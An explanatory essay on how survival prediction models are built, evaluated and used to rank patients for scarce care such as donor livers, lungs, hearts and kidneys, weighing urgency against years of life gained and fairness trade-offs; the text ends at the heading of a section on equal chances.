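# Survival Predictions and the Fair Allocation of Scarce Healthcare

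## How survival predictions are made and used to ration care

A survival prediction is an estimate of how long a person will live, or how long it will be until some other event, such as admission to a nursing home. Doctors use these estimates to advise patients and choose treatments. Health systems also use them to ration care by deciding who goes first when there isn't enough for everyone who needs it.

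Donor organs are the best-known case. The United States ranks people waiting for a liver mainly by MELD, a score of their short-term risk of death, and ranks lung candidates by a points system that includes two survival predictions. *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis* (Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2022) points out that hospitals short of resources, such as intensive-care beds in an epidemic, may need survival models to rank patients by risk. Maryland used to fill places in its home-care programme for older and disabled people in order of arrival, but since October 2019 it has ranked the waiting list by predicted time to nursing-home admission, according to *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Survival Models* (Keya, Islam and colleagues, 2021). Doctors use the Kidney Failure Risk Equation to decide which patients to send to a kidney specialist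 first. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a standard example of a prediction used to allocate limited care.

People disagree about whether a ranking of patients should aim to rescue those who would otherwise die soonest, add the most years of life, or serve some other goal. They also disagree about what makes a prediction fair when a model is less accurate for some groups than for others. Both disputes depend on details of how the predictions work.

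### Survival data and the problem of censoring

Survival data record each person's characteristics at the start (age, diagnosis, test results), a length of time, and whether that time ended in the event being studied, such as death. Often the time ended instead because the study closed while the patient was still alive, the patient moved away, or something else prevented further observation. Statisticians call such a patient censored and know only that the event had not happened by a certain date.

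Censoring can affect most of a dataset. In *Data mining for censored time-to-event data*, Bandyopadhyay, Wolfson and colleagues (2014) wanted to predict the five-year risk of heart attack and stroke from the records of a large health system in the American Midwest. For 71% of the patients, the records were too short to show whether an event had occurred within five years. Records can end early when people change jobs and therefore insurance.

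There are two tempting shortcuts, and both give wrong answers. Take four invented patients:

| Patient | What the record shows | Risk score from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | died in month 4 | 3.0 |
| Ben | moved away, alive, in month 6 | 1.5 |
| Cleo | died in month 10 | 0.8 |
| Dan | died in month 22 | 1.2 |

The estimated share of such patients who survive a year depends on how the analyst treats Ben. Dropping him gives one in three, or 33%, while counting him as a survivor gives two in four, or 50%. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, includes Ben only for the time he was under observation. Three of the four patients survived past month 4, which gives 75%. Of the two patients still under observation in month 10, Cleo died and the other survived, which gives 50%. Multiplying these two percentages gives a one-year survival estimate of 37.5%.

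Dropping censored patients leaves too many early deaths in the data, because patients who live a long time are more likely to outlast the observation period. A model trained only on the remaining patients will generally predict too short a life, as *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) explains. Counting censored patients as event-free instead makes the predicted risk too low. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) measured both effects in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, which predicted the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease for 3.66 million patients of English general practices. When they removed the patients who had left early without an event, 0.45 million remained, and these were older on average because young people change practices more. Models that treated the patients who left as event-free, as many popular machine-learning methods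 do by default, predicted risks well below those that occurred.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that Ben's prospects when he left were about the same as those of the people who stayed. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, warn that the standard methods fail if patients leave because they are getting worse. The assumption is hard to defend for a transplant waiting list, because a transplant ends the observation of how long the patient would have lived without one, and many allocation rules send organs to the sickest first. Models can reduce the problem by assuming only that leaving is unrelated to prognosis among patients with the same recorded characteristics, but how well this works depends on how complete the records are.

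Two functions describe survival over time. The survival function S(t) is the probability that an event such as death has not happened by time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among people who have not yet had it. Each determines the other through S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du). For example, a constant hazard of 2% a month leaves about 79% of people alive after a year.

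The area under the survival curve is the expected time alive within the chosen horizon. For the four patients and a one-year horizon, the curve stays at 100% for four months, at 75% for the next six and at 37.5% for the last two, so the area is 4 + 4.5 + 0.75 = 9.25 months. With a two-year horizon, it is 13 months. Leaving Ben out would make it 12. Someone has to choose the horizon, and survival beyond it does not count.

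### The Cox model

Kaplan–Meier curves describe a whole group. To rank patients, a health system needs a prediction for each of them, and the usual tool is the model that the statistician David Cox published in 1972:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βᵀx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, a curve over time that all patients share. The patient's characteristics are x, their weights are β, and βᵀx is the sum of each characteristic times its weight. The exponential turns that sum into a positive multiplier. The multiplier stays the same over time, so a patient with a multiplier of 2 has twice the baseline hazard in both the first week and the third year. The constant multiplier and the additive sum are both strong assumptions. Later models, such as the neural network DeepSurv, replace the sum with a more flexible function and keep the rest.

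The fitting method, partial likelihood, takes the deaths one at a time. For each death, it calculates the probability, given the weights, that this patient would be the one to die out of all those still under observation. Suppose the scores in the table are the multipliers. When Ada died, the four scores added up to 6.5, so the model gave her a 3.0/6.5, or 46%, chance of being the one who died. When Cleo died, only she and Dan were left, so her chance was 0.8/2.0, or 40%. Dan was the only patient left when he died, so his chance was 100%. The product of the three chances is about 18%. The software adjusts β, which is the same for all patients, to make this product as large as possible. Ben's score is in the first denominator but not the later ones, so the method uses his six months of observation without requiring a guess about what happened to him afterwards.

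The baseline hazard and the dates cancel out of each of these fractions, so only the order of events matters. Partial likelihood therefore produces a ranking, and the analyst must then estimate the baseline to turn the ranking into probabilities or days.

### From a patient's record to an offer

Lung allocation in the United States shows the whole process, from predicting survival to rationing organs. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency responsible for transplant policy, updated its *guide to calculating lung composite allocation score* in May 2026. The guide works through the example of an invented candidate, a 51-year-old with emphysema who needs two litres of oxygen a minute at rest and can walk 800 feet in six minutes.

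Each item in the record has a published weight. Age adds 1.44 to the sum and the carbon dioxide level in the blood adds 0.66. The oxygen requirement, a recent rise in carbon dioxide and the kidney test add smaller amounts. Being able to manage daily life without help subtracts 0.60, and the walking distance subtracts 0.80. The total is 1.12, and exp(1.12) is about 3.06, so this candidate's hazard on the waiting list is about three times the baseline. The candidate's probability of being alive on a given day is the baseline probability raised to the power 3.06. On a day when 95% of baseline patients would still be alive, this candidate's probability is about 85%. For some characteristics, the calculation uses a healthy person's value when a test result is missing.

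Adding up a patient's daily survival probabilities over a year gives the area under the survival curve, which is the number of days the patient is expected to live in the next year without a transplant. This number is the prediction of urgency. A separate Cox model predicts the number of days the patient would live in the five years after a transplant.

The expected days of survival are then converted into points. Urgency points equal (25^(1 − days/365) − 1)/24 multiplied by 23.6, the maximum. The curve is deliberately steep at the urgent end, so a candidate with half a year of expected survival gets only a sixth of the points. Points for survival after the transplant rise in a straight line to the same maximum. Together, these two predictions account for less than half of the available points. In another of the guide's examples, a 69-year-old with 200 expected days without a transplant and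 1,270 with one gets 3.2 points for urgency and 16.4 for survival afterwards. Blood type, height, antibodies, a past organ donation and the distance from the donor hospital bring the total to 40.7. A 16-year-old in the same guide has 347 expected days without a transplant, and so gets almost no urgency points, but scores 67.6 because being a child is worth 18.9 points and this patient is very hard to match.

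When a donor lung becomes available, a computer ranks the medically eligible candidates by score. The first candidate gets the first offer, and if the hospital declines on the patient's behalf, the offer goes to the next. Some lungs are allocated out of this order, and in October 2025 HRSA documented a rise in such cases that correlated with the introduction of the points system in 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) records that the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the allocation rules, responded that November with an emergency decision to raise the weight on distance from 10 points to 15 and shrink the other weights in proportion. The reasons were logistical, to do with travel and communication, but the change also reduced the weight on each of the two survival predictions from 25 points to 23.6.

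### Good ranking and good numbers

The concordance index, or C-index, is the usual measure of how well a survival model ranks patients. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who had the event first also had the higher risk score. A pair is comparable if the record shows which patient had the event first.

The four patients make six pairs. Ada died before any of the others died or left, so all three of her pairs are comparable, including the one with Ben. Cleo and Dan are also comparable. Ben can't be compared with Cleo or Dan, because he left in month 6 and may have died in month 7 or be alive today. Of the four comparable pairs, the model ranks Ada's three correctly. It ranks Cleo and Dan incorrectly, because Cleo died first but had the lower score, 0.8 against Dan's 1.2. The C-index is therefore 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking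 gives 1.

The index does not depend on the size of the scores, so it would still be 0.75 if they were all divided by ten. Li and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model gives every patient who will have the event a risk between 50.2% and 50.3%, and everybody else 50%. The model ranks patients perfectly, but its percentages are useless as estimates of risk because it lacks calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the share of people who have the event.

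Real models can fail in the same way. QRISK3 is a Cox model that predicts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, built on British health records. *Determining cardiovascular risk in patients with unattributed chest pain* applied it to 374,917 British patients who had seen their doctor about chest pain with no established cause. The model ranked patients by risk well, with a C-statistic (a close relative of the C-index) of 0.79. But the predicted risk was only about half the observed risk.

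Models that perform similarly overall can also give the same patient different risks. Li and colleagues compared 19 prediction methods with C-statistics of about 0.87. Of the 223,815 patients whose risk was above 7.5% under QRISK3, 57.8% would have fallen below that threshold under another model. Some of this gap must come from censoring, since many of the other models ignored it and so predicted risks that were too low; only 13.6% of the patients at or below the threshold would have moved above it. Still, that is a large share of patients whose treatment would depend on which model was chosen.

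Whether bad calibration matters depends on how the predictions are used. A programme with fifty places and one queue can take the fifty highest scores, so only their order matters. But a rule that refers everyone above a given risk to a specialist will refer far too few or far too many people if the predicted risks are wrong. Calibration also matters in any scheme that combines predictions. If the lung model overestimated the 69-year-old's days without a transplant as 250 instead of 200, the urgency points would fall from 3.2 to 1.7. If it did this for everybody, urgency would count for less relative to distance and the other factors. Subtracting one prediction from another to find how much life a transplant would add also requires accurate numbers.

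Wang and colleagues argue that ranking patients correctly matters more than calibration when resources are scarce, and this is mostly right for a single queue. They also write that a model can be perfectly calibrated even when its ranking is entirely wrong. This is true only if calibration just means that the average prediction matches the overall event rate. If predictions match event rates at every score, patients with higher scores do have more events, so the ranking cannot be entirely wrong. It can still be nearly uninformative, because a model that gives everybody the average risk is perfectly calibrated.

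Even a single queue requires predictions to be calibrated consistently across groups. Suppose a model predicts half the true risk for every patient in one group and the correct risk for every patient in another. The order within each group does not change, but in the combined queue, members of the first group fall behind healthier people from the second.

### Three definitions of a fair prediction

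Researchers have proposed many tests of algorithmic fairness, and most of those that compare groups are versions of independence, separation or sufficiency.

Independence means that predictions do not depend on group membership. A care programme satisfies independence if it gives priority to the same share of men as of women, even if the two groups' needs differ.

Separation means that people with the same true outcome get similar scores whatever their group. Among patients who would die within the year, Black and white patients should have the same chance of a high score, and the same should hold among those who would live.

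Sufficiency means that a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. If 100 men and 100 women each have a 30% predicted risk of an event, about 30 people in each group should have it. In practice, sufficiency is calibration within each group.

In general, no score can satisfy all three together if the groups differ in their true risk, although each sounds reasonable. In an invented example, groups 1 and 2 have 100 patients each, and 40 patients in group 1 and 20 in group 2 will die within a year. A model gives every patient a risk of either 60% or 10%.

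| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored 60% | 60, of whom 36 die | 20, of whom 12 die |
| Patients scored 10% | 40, of whom 4 die | 80, of whom 8 die |
| Average score | 40% | 20% |
| Share of those who die who had the high score | 90% | 60% |
| Share of survivors who had the high score | 40% | 10% |

Sufficiency holds exactly because a score of 60% corresponds to an actual rate of 60% in both groups, and a score of 10% to a rate of 10%. Independence fails because the groups' average scores differ. Separation also fails, which would matter to patients. If everyone with the high score gets the scarce treatment, it reaches nine in ten of the dying patients in group 1 but only six in ten in group 2.

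A better model would narrow that gap, but when the groups' death rates differ, only a perfect model can close it and stay calibrated. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Let y be the average score of the patients who die and x the average score of those who survive. Separation requires x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of deaths there. So in group 1, 60x + 40y = 40, and in group 2, 80x + 20y = 20. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the model must give every survivor a risk of zero and everyone who dies a risk of 100%. If the two groups had the same death rate, the equations would be identical and have many solutions.

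Independence also conflicts with calibration and separation, because it requires both groups to have the same average score. Calibrated scores average 40% in one group and 20% in the other, matching their death rates. Scores that satisfy separation can have equal averages only if x equals y, in which case the model does not distinguish those who will die from those who will live.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to satisfying both calibration and separation only when prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' risks are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risks, so replacing the computer with a committee of doctors would not avoid the problem. It does not establish which criterion to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they did not intend to recommend one.

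The theorem concerns outcomes that either happen or do not, so applying it to survival requires an outcome with a fixed horizon, such as death within a year. Some researchers avoid this by building group versions of the C-index, which compare the order of events directly. Censoring complicates both approaches. Independence can be checked from the scores alone, but separation and sufficiency compare scores with what happened, which nobody knows for a censored patient like Ben. If one group changes insurer or drops out of follow-up more often than another, there is less evidence about whether the model treats that group fairly.

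## Ranking patients by urgency or by years of life gained

Suppose two patients, P and Q, need the same donor organ. P can expect to live 0.2 years (about ten weeks) without a transplant and 1.5 years with one. Q can expect to live one year without a transplant and eight years with one. P comes first if patients are ranked by urgency, because P would die sooner without the organ, but Q comes first if they are ranked by years of life gained, because Q would gain seven years and P would gain 1.3.

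People who favour urgency think the patient in the most danger has the strongest claim to help. P has ten weeks left, while Q has a year, in which time another organ may become available. On this view, Q's longer future does not reduce P's need.

People who favour benefit reply that both patients will die without a transplant, Q only some months after P. The organ can add 1.3 years to P's life or seven to Q's. They count a year of life equally whoever lives it, so they don't think P's earlier death justifies choosing the smaller gain.

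The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, distinguishes both aims from utility, which means giving the organ to whoever would live longest after the transplant. Utility ignores how long the patient would live without a transplant, so someone who would live nine years without one and ten with one would go ahead of Q, although the organ would add only one year. All three aims were considered for the UK's national liver scheme, which has ranked most adults by benefit since 2018.

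Ranking patients by urgency and ranking them by years of life gained often lead to the same choice. If all patients would live equally long after a transplant, those who would die soonest without one would gain the most, and the two rankings would be identical. They differ only because some patients would live much longer after a transplant than others, so the choice between them matters most where these differences are large and doctors can predict them.

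### Livers and home care

The best-known urgency score began as a tool for a different decision. In 2000 Michael Malinchoc, Patrick Kamath and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic wanted to predict which patients with cirrhosis would die soon after TIPS, a procedure that relieves pressure in the veins around the liver. They fitted a Cox model to 231 patients. Their work became MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, which the US transplant system adopted in this form:

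MELD = 3.78 · ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 · ln(INR) + 9.57 · ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver removes from the blood. INR measures how slowly the blood clots, which matters because the liver makes clotting proteins. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. A patient with a bilirubin of 3 mg/dL, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 mg/dL scores 15. If creatinine doubles, the score rises to 22. The weights are ten times those of the underlying Cox model, so ten extra points multiply the predicted hazard by about 2.7. The transplant system dropped a term for the cause of the liver disease and replaced it with the constant 6.43. Test results below 1 count as 1, creatinine above 4 counts as 4, and the score is capped at 40.

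The United States began ranking liver patients by MELD in February 2002. The previous rules sorted patients into a few broad classes and relied heavily on waiting time within each class. They also gave priority to patients in intensive care, which gave doctors a reason to admit patients there. MELD uses only the results of three blood tests, which are harder to influence.

In the first year under MELD, new registrations fell by about 12%, probably because joining the list early no longer helped. Deaths on the list fell by about 3.5%, and early survival after transplant hardly changed. Some of this modest improvement may have come from a rise in transplants that year.

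There is better evidence that MELD directs livers to people who benefit from them. In 2005 Robert Merion and colleagues compared American patients who had received a liver with those still waiting. Over about a year, patients with scores below 15 were more likely to die if they had the transplant, because the operation was more dangerous than their disease. The benefit of a transplant grew with the score, so the sickest patients gained the most. In the short term, then, urgency is a good guide to who benefits from a liver transplant. The current version, MELD 3.0, uses more information.

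Maryland applies the same principle when it ranks people on its home-care list by predicted time to nursing-home admission. The programme is a Medicaid waiver, which lets a state offer extra services to a limited number of people. Keya and colleagues argue that care at home can keep people out of institutions, which improves their lives and saves public money.

However, this argument is about benefit, and Maryland's list ranks people by urgency. Suppose one applicant will enter a nursing home next month with or without help, while another would enter in eight months without it but could stay at home for years with it. The list puts the first applicant ahead, although only the second would gain much. Ranking by benefit would also require predicting how long each person could stay at home with the services.

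Data on waiting lists for care are not public, so Keya and colleagues tested their methods on three other datasets, one of them about criminal reoffending. Because they did not measure what happened to people in Maryland after the change, their paper does not show whether the new ranking has kept more people out of nursing homes than first come, first served did.

### Hearts

The American heart allocation system also prioritizes urgent patients, but it measures urgency largely by the treatment they are receiving. Since October 2018 it has sorted adult candidates into six statuses, with status 1 the most urgent. Blood type and distance from the donor also affect priority, and patients in the same tier are ranked by time on the waiting list, according to *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026). The system does not directly consider how long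 a patient will live after the transplant.

*Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* (Fatma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the patients in the top two statuses. Among those who met the standard criteria for status 1, 72% were on ECMO, a machine that takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back. In status 2, 66% had a balloon pump, a less drastic device that inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help the heart.

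Such devices show how sick a patient is only if doctors reserve them for patients who need them. But doctors choose the treatment and know which status it brings, so their choices can affect the queue without anyone lying. If either drugs or a balloon pump would be reasonable, the pump may get the patient a heart much sooner, so a doctor who wants the best for the patient has a reason to choose it. The patient then takes on the risks of the device partly to gain priority, and other doctors have to choose the pump too or see their patients fall behind. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) identifies device use as especially prone to such manipulation.

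The 2018 system has had successes. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* reports that deaths among the most urgent patients fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years. (The rate can exceed 100 because these patients usually wait for weeks, so each patient-year combines the waits of many patients.) Among high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO, the share who died or became too ill for a transplant fell from 19% to 7%, according to *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*. *Sex-Specific Trends in Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support Use* followed patients on temporary heart support. For men, time on the list fell from 84 days to 16 and deaths on the list fell from 9.9% to 3.6%. For women, time on the list fell from 76 days to 13 and deaths fell from 13% to 3.8%.

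Faster transplants must explain much of this, since patients who wait two weeks have less time in which to die than patients who wait twelve. But if doctors began to use balloon pumps on healthier patients, death rates among patients with devices would have fallen even if nobody's chances had improved. These before-and-after comparisons cannot fully separate the two explanations. The risks vary widely by device. In *Sex-Specific Trends*, patients on ECMO had about five times the hazard of dying while on the waiting list as patients with balloon pumps.

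Doctors can also ask a review board for an exception, which gives a patient a higher status than the standard criteria allow. Fatma and colleagues note that 38.6% of 26,300 candidates used such requests between October 2018 and September 2024, and that boards refuse fewer than 5%. In their sample, 1,293 of the 2,143 patients in the top two statuses had exceptions.

One proposed remedy is to rank heart patients by a mortality score, as MELD does for liver patients. *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant* (Zhang, Narang, Jasseron and colleagues, 2024) introduces the US Candidate Risk Score (US-CRS), which predicts death within six weeks of joining the waiting list. The score runs to 50 points and uses seven variables. Four are blood measurements: albumin, bilirubin, kidney function and BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The other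 three are the kind of BNP test used, whether the patient has a long-term heart pump, and whether the patient has ever needed strong short-term support such as ECMO.

The score does not count balloon pumps as short-term support. When Zhang and colleagues added them and a similar device to that category, the measured effect of short-term support on the risk of death fell by 54%. This suggests these devices are a much weaker sign of danger than ECMO, although they are the usual route to status 2. Excluding them also prevents doctors from raising a patient's score by inserting one. Doctors could still raise it by using ECMO, but that is a far more serious step.

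In Zhang and colleagues' test, the US-CRS had a C-index of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the six statuses and 0.69 for a similar French score. Other researchers have also found the statuses crude. *Evaluation of the OPTN Six-Status Heart Allocation System* covers 19,275 candidates and reports that the statuses underestimate risk for the sickest. In an earlier analysis covered by The Hospitalist, patients in status 5 had lower survival than those in status 4, who have higher priority.

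Fatma and colleagues used the score to check whether exceptions go to patients who are as sick as their status implies. They counted a score below 40 as fairly low, because it puts a patient outside the riskiest fifth of the candidates used to build the score. In status 1, 33% of patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 2% of those who met the standard criteria. In status 2, the figures were 41% and 19%. They conclude that review boards have granted many exceptions to patients with relatively low urgency.

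Part of this gap arises because ECMO raises a patient's score, and 72% of the standard status 1 patients were on it, compared with 5% of those with exceptions. But ECMO patients really are at much higher risk, and ECMO can't explain the gap in status 2, where almost nobody is on it. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* is more favorable to exceptions. It also finds that patients with exceptions die less often than others in their status. However, status 1 patients with exceptions die more often than standard status 2 patients, and status 2 patients with exceptions die more often than standard status 3 patients, so on average the exceptions put people in roughly the right place. The two findings are compatible, because the average placement can be right even if many patients with exceptions belong in a lower status.

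The US-CRS is least accurate among the patients who are next in line for a heart. Fatma and colleagues measured its accuracy with the AUC, which uses the same scale as the C-index. The AUC was above 0.8 in statuses 3 and 4, but in statuses 1 and 2 it was only 0.72 for standard patients and 0.68 for those with exceptions. The ranges of uncertainty in the top statuses are so wide (0.59 to 0.77 for patients with exceptions) that accuracy could differ substantially between the two groups, although Fatma and colleagues say that the score works equally well for both.

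The original score also did not correct for the censoring that occurs when sicker patients get transplants sooner. Slides from CDRG, a research group in Minneapolis, describe a second version that gives extra weight to patients who stayed on the list, to make up for similar patients who left it. This version also predicts removal from the list because of deterioration, which matters because the training data contain 923 such removals and only 765 deaths.

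A score like this could supply the urgency part of a points system for hearts, similar to the one for lungs. But in July 2025 the government told the transplant network to pause work on the heart system, and members of the network's heart committee were deeply concerned about the safety of heart patients, according to minutes from OPTN (2025). The pause was meant to free time to deal with organs allocated out of order, and in September the committee's chair expected it to last up to about a year. In October 2026 Fatma and colleagues still described the six statuses as the current system.

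### Lungs

Until 2005 the United States ranked lung patients mainly by waiting time. The Lung Allocation Score, introduced that May, was the first American organ score to combine urgency with survival after the transplant. It used predictions of how many days a patient would live during the next year without a transplant (W) and during the first year after one (T).

Lung Allocation Score = 100 · (T − 2W + 730) / 1095

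The 730 and the 1095 only convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100. The rest of the formula, T − 2W, equals (T − W) − W. The first term is the benefit within a year and the second is urgency, so the score counted both. A day less of expected life without a transplant raised the score twice as much as a day more with one.

After 2005, waiting times and deaths on the list fell, and survival in the first year after transplant held roughly steady even though recipients were sicker. But the one-year horizon made the score mostly a measure of urgency, because the large majority of recipients survive the first year and so T varied little between patients. A patient who would live for 15 years after a transplant scored about the same as one who would live for two.

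The composite score that replaced it in March 2023 extends the period counted after transplant to five years and gives the two predictions equal weight. The old and new scores rank P and Q in opposite orders. The table treats their lifespans as certain and leaves out blood type, distance and every other factor that earns points.

| Ranking | P | Q | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency: years without a transplant | 0.2 | 1 | P |
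| Benefit: years gained | 1.3 | 7 | Q |
| 2005 lung score | 87 | 33 | P |
| Composite lung score: points for the two survival predictions | 11.9 + 7.1 = 19.0 | 0 + 23.6 = 23.6 | Q |

Both patients survive the first year after transplant, so only P's danger counts under the 2005 score. Under the composite score, Q gets full marks for surviving five years, which outweighs P's urgency. If P had only five weeks left instead of ten, however, P would score 24.2 and go first.

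This happens because the composite score is not a pure measure of benefit, even though its two predictions have equal maximum points. A pure measure would give one day less of predicted survival without a transplant the same weight as one day more after it. In the composite score, the urgency curve is so steep that for a patient close to death, a day less without a transplant counts about 17 times as much as a day more afterwards. The two count equally for a patient with about 320 days left, and below that point the score favours urgency.

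Early results are good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the first national and multi-hospital studies, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the composite score. These studies compare periods before and after the change, and the supply of usable lungs was already growing, so the score may not explain all of the improvement. The first patients to receive lungs under it will not reach five years after transplant until March 2028, so nobody can fully check before then whether the new weight on long-term survival adds years of life.

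The change also lowered transplant rates for patients with blood type O soon after its launch, and the network had to give these patients more points that September. Before the launch, Valapour and colleagues had simulated six versions of the score on data from real waiting lists. In a public comment to OPTN, Neeraj Sinha blames the simulations for underestimating the effect of a change in the blood-type rules.

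Some doctors think the composite score now gives too much weight to long-term survival. In another comment to OPTN, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, argue that this puts older people with lung fibrosis at a disadvantage. Fibrosis often kills quickly and unpredictably, and patients with its most common form typically live about 4.9 years after a transplant. A younger recipient may live longer, but these patients still gain a lot. This is a fair criticism of any score that rewards survival after transplant for its own sake, but a weaker one of ranking by benefit, which also takes into account how soon a patient would die without the organ.

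The emergency increase in the weight on distance took effect on 7 May 2026. It reduced the weight on both survival predictions equally, so the balance between them did not change. The network's lung committee unanimously opposed the change. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote that, according to the committee's modelling, the change would increase deaths on the waiting list, especially among patients who are hard to match.

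### Kidneys

Kidney failure is less immediately deadly because dialysis can keep people alive for years. Urgency therefore matters less, and waiting time has long counted for much more. In December 2014 the United States added a rule about who gets the best kidneys.

The rule uses two scores. The Kidney Donor Profile Index estimates how long a donated kidney will last compared with others. The Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score, or EPTS, uses only four facts (age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant) to estimate how long an adult candidate will live after a transplant. The system offers the 20% of kidneys with the longest expected life to the 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival before it offers those kidneys to most other adults.

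Matching kidneys to patients by how long each is expected to last is meant to avoid two kinds of waste. If a 75-year-old receives a kidney that could work for 25 years, much of its useful life will probably be lost when the recipient dies. If a 25-year-old receives one that lasts for eight years, the recipient will need another and rejoin the queue. Swapping the two kidneys could add years of life without using more organs.

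This rule follows utility more closely than benefit, because EPTS does not subtract the years a person would live on dialysis. Both aims often favor the same kidney candidates, since young and otherwise healthy people tend to gain the most years from a transplant. But a healthy candidate who would also do well on dialysis gets the same credit as one who would not.

Simulations before the change projected about 8,000 extra years of life from each year's transplants. *simKAP*, a later simulation of kidney allocation, tested two kinds of matching inspired by the American rule and also found better long-term survival among recipients. In practice, the rule shifted the best kidneys towards younger people. Its effect on total years of life is harder to measure, because other parts of the system changed on the same day and the gains would take decades to appear in full. The network had planned to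 replace the 2014 system with a points score, but the July 2025 pause covered that work too.

### How well each outcome can be predicted

Supporters of urgency have a practical argument as well as a moral one, because doctors can predict who will die soon without a transplant better than who will live long after one. The British Liver Trust lists this among the reasons for ranking by need. MELD has a C-index of about 0.83 for death on the liver waiting list within three months, and the US-CRS reaches 0.76 for hearts. Models of survival after a heart, lung or liver transplant usually score between 0.55 and 0.70, and EPTS scores about 0.69 for kidneys.

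These numbers come from different groups of patients, so small differences between them mean little. A model gets a higher C-index when patients range from very sick to fairly healthy than when they are all similar, as the drop in the US-CRS's accuracy in the top heart statuses shows. Transplant recipients are fairly similar because hospitals have already turned away patients with poor prospects. Still, there are good reasons to think survival after transplant really is harder to predict than survival on the waiting list. A death within weeks on the list is usually caused by organ failure that blood tests can already detect. A death five years after a transplant may be caused by an infection, cancer or rejection that nobody could have foreseen, and survival also depends on the donor organ and the surgery.

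*Development of a risk score predicting survival after adult heart transplantation* presents an American score that predicts survival in the first year after a heart transplant, based on data from 9,071 recipients. The score is meant partly to help doctors avoid futile transplants, in which the patient dies soon after receiving the organ. But about nine in ten American heart recipients survive the first year, so even a perfect one-year model would single out only the remaining one in ten. Most of the difference between patients in years gained arises after the first year, when survival is hardest to predict.

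Weak predictions alone do not refute the case for ranking by benefit. Suppose a model cannot distinguish P's prospects after a transplant from Q's. If it is well calibrated, it will predict the average, 4.75 years, for both. P's predicted gain is then 4.55 years and Q's is 3.75, so ranking by benefit puts P first, as ranking by urgency does. The less a calibrated model can distinguish between patients' prospects after transplant, the closer a benefit ranking comes to an urgency ranking.

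A little information is also enough to change the order. Q can expect to live 0.8 years longer than P without a transplant, so Q goes first if the model predicts that Q would live more than 0.8 years longer than P after one. The true difference after a transplant is 6.5 years, so the model needs to detect only about an eighth of it.

Over a long horizon, a benefit ranking depends mostly on predictions of survival after a transplant, which are harder to make than predictions of survival without one. Urgent patients differ by weeks or months in how long they would live without a transplant, but patients can differ by many years in how long they would live after one. Ranking by benefit therefore becomes almost the same as ranking by utility. If the model is overconfident and predicts large differences where the real ones are small, a ranking based on its predictions could pass over patients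 like P for no gain.

### Whether the other patient can wait

Much of the appeal of ranking patients by urgency comes from the hope of saving both. If a second organ is certain to arrive in six months and nobody else needs it, P should have the first one and Q the second. Giving the first organ to Q would let P die and leave the second unused.

That reasoning works for a temporary shortage, such as when a hospital has one free intensive-care bed tonight and expects several more tomorrow. It works less well when there are always more patients than organs. If other patients like Q are also waiting, the second organ will save someone whoever gets the first. Giving two organs to P and Q adds 8.3 years of life, while giving them to two patients like Q adds 14. Over ten organs, always choosing patients like P adds 13 years, and always choosing patients like Q adds 70.

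Real waiting lists are less extreme than this example, and many urgent patients do very well after a transplant, as Merion and colleagues found for livers. But the example shows that ranking by urgency can lose years of life when the sickest patients also have the poorest prospects, and simulations suggest that this loss is real. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation* describes a simulation by Medved and colleagues that used 49,566 heart records. Projected survival was longer on average when a neural network allocated the hearts than when they were allocated by waiting time or clinical rules. Such projections rely on estimated outcomes for transplants that never took place, so errors in the survival model carry over into the estimated gains.

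Patients can also get worse while they wait. Sinha argues that giving priority to the sickest patients encourages doctors to refer patients later, because a moderately ill patient gains little from being on the list. By the time these patients reach the front, they may be too frail to benefit fully from new lungs. In this way, the system turns patients like Q into patients like P. Sinha admits that it is hard to prove this has shortened lives, since nobody can observe the same patients under a different system. But if he is right, comparing P and Q on a single day understates the harm of ranking patients by urgency.

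Ranking by benefit has the opposite problem, because a patient like P may never reach the front if new patients with better prospects keep joining the list. Ranking by urgency at least gives every patient more priority as death approaches. Ranking by benefit does so only if the patient's expected survival after the transplant falls more slowly than expected survival without it. If a patient deteriorates so much that both fall by the same amount, the patient gets closer to death without moving up the list.

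## The case for limits on ranking by predicted survival

Ranking by benefit relies on adding up years of life across patients, as in the comparison of ten organs given to patients like P with ten given to patients like Q. Some philosophers object to adding years together this way. Others accept that years of life matter but think fairness between patients should limit how far predicted survival decides who gets care.

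### Equal chances

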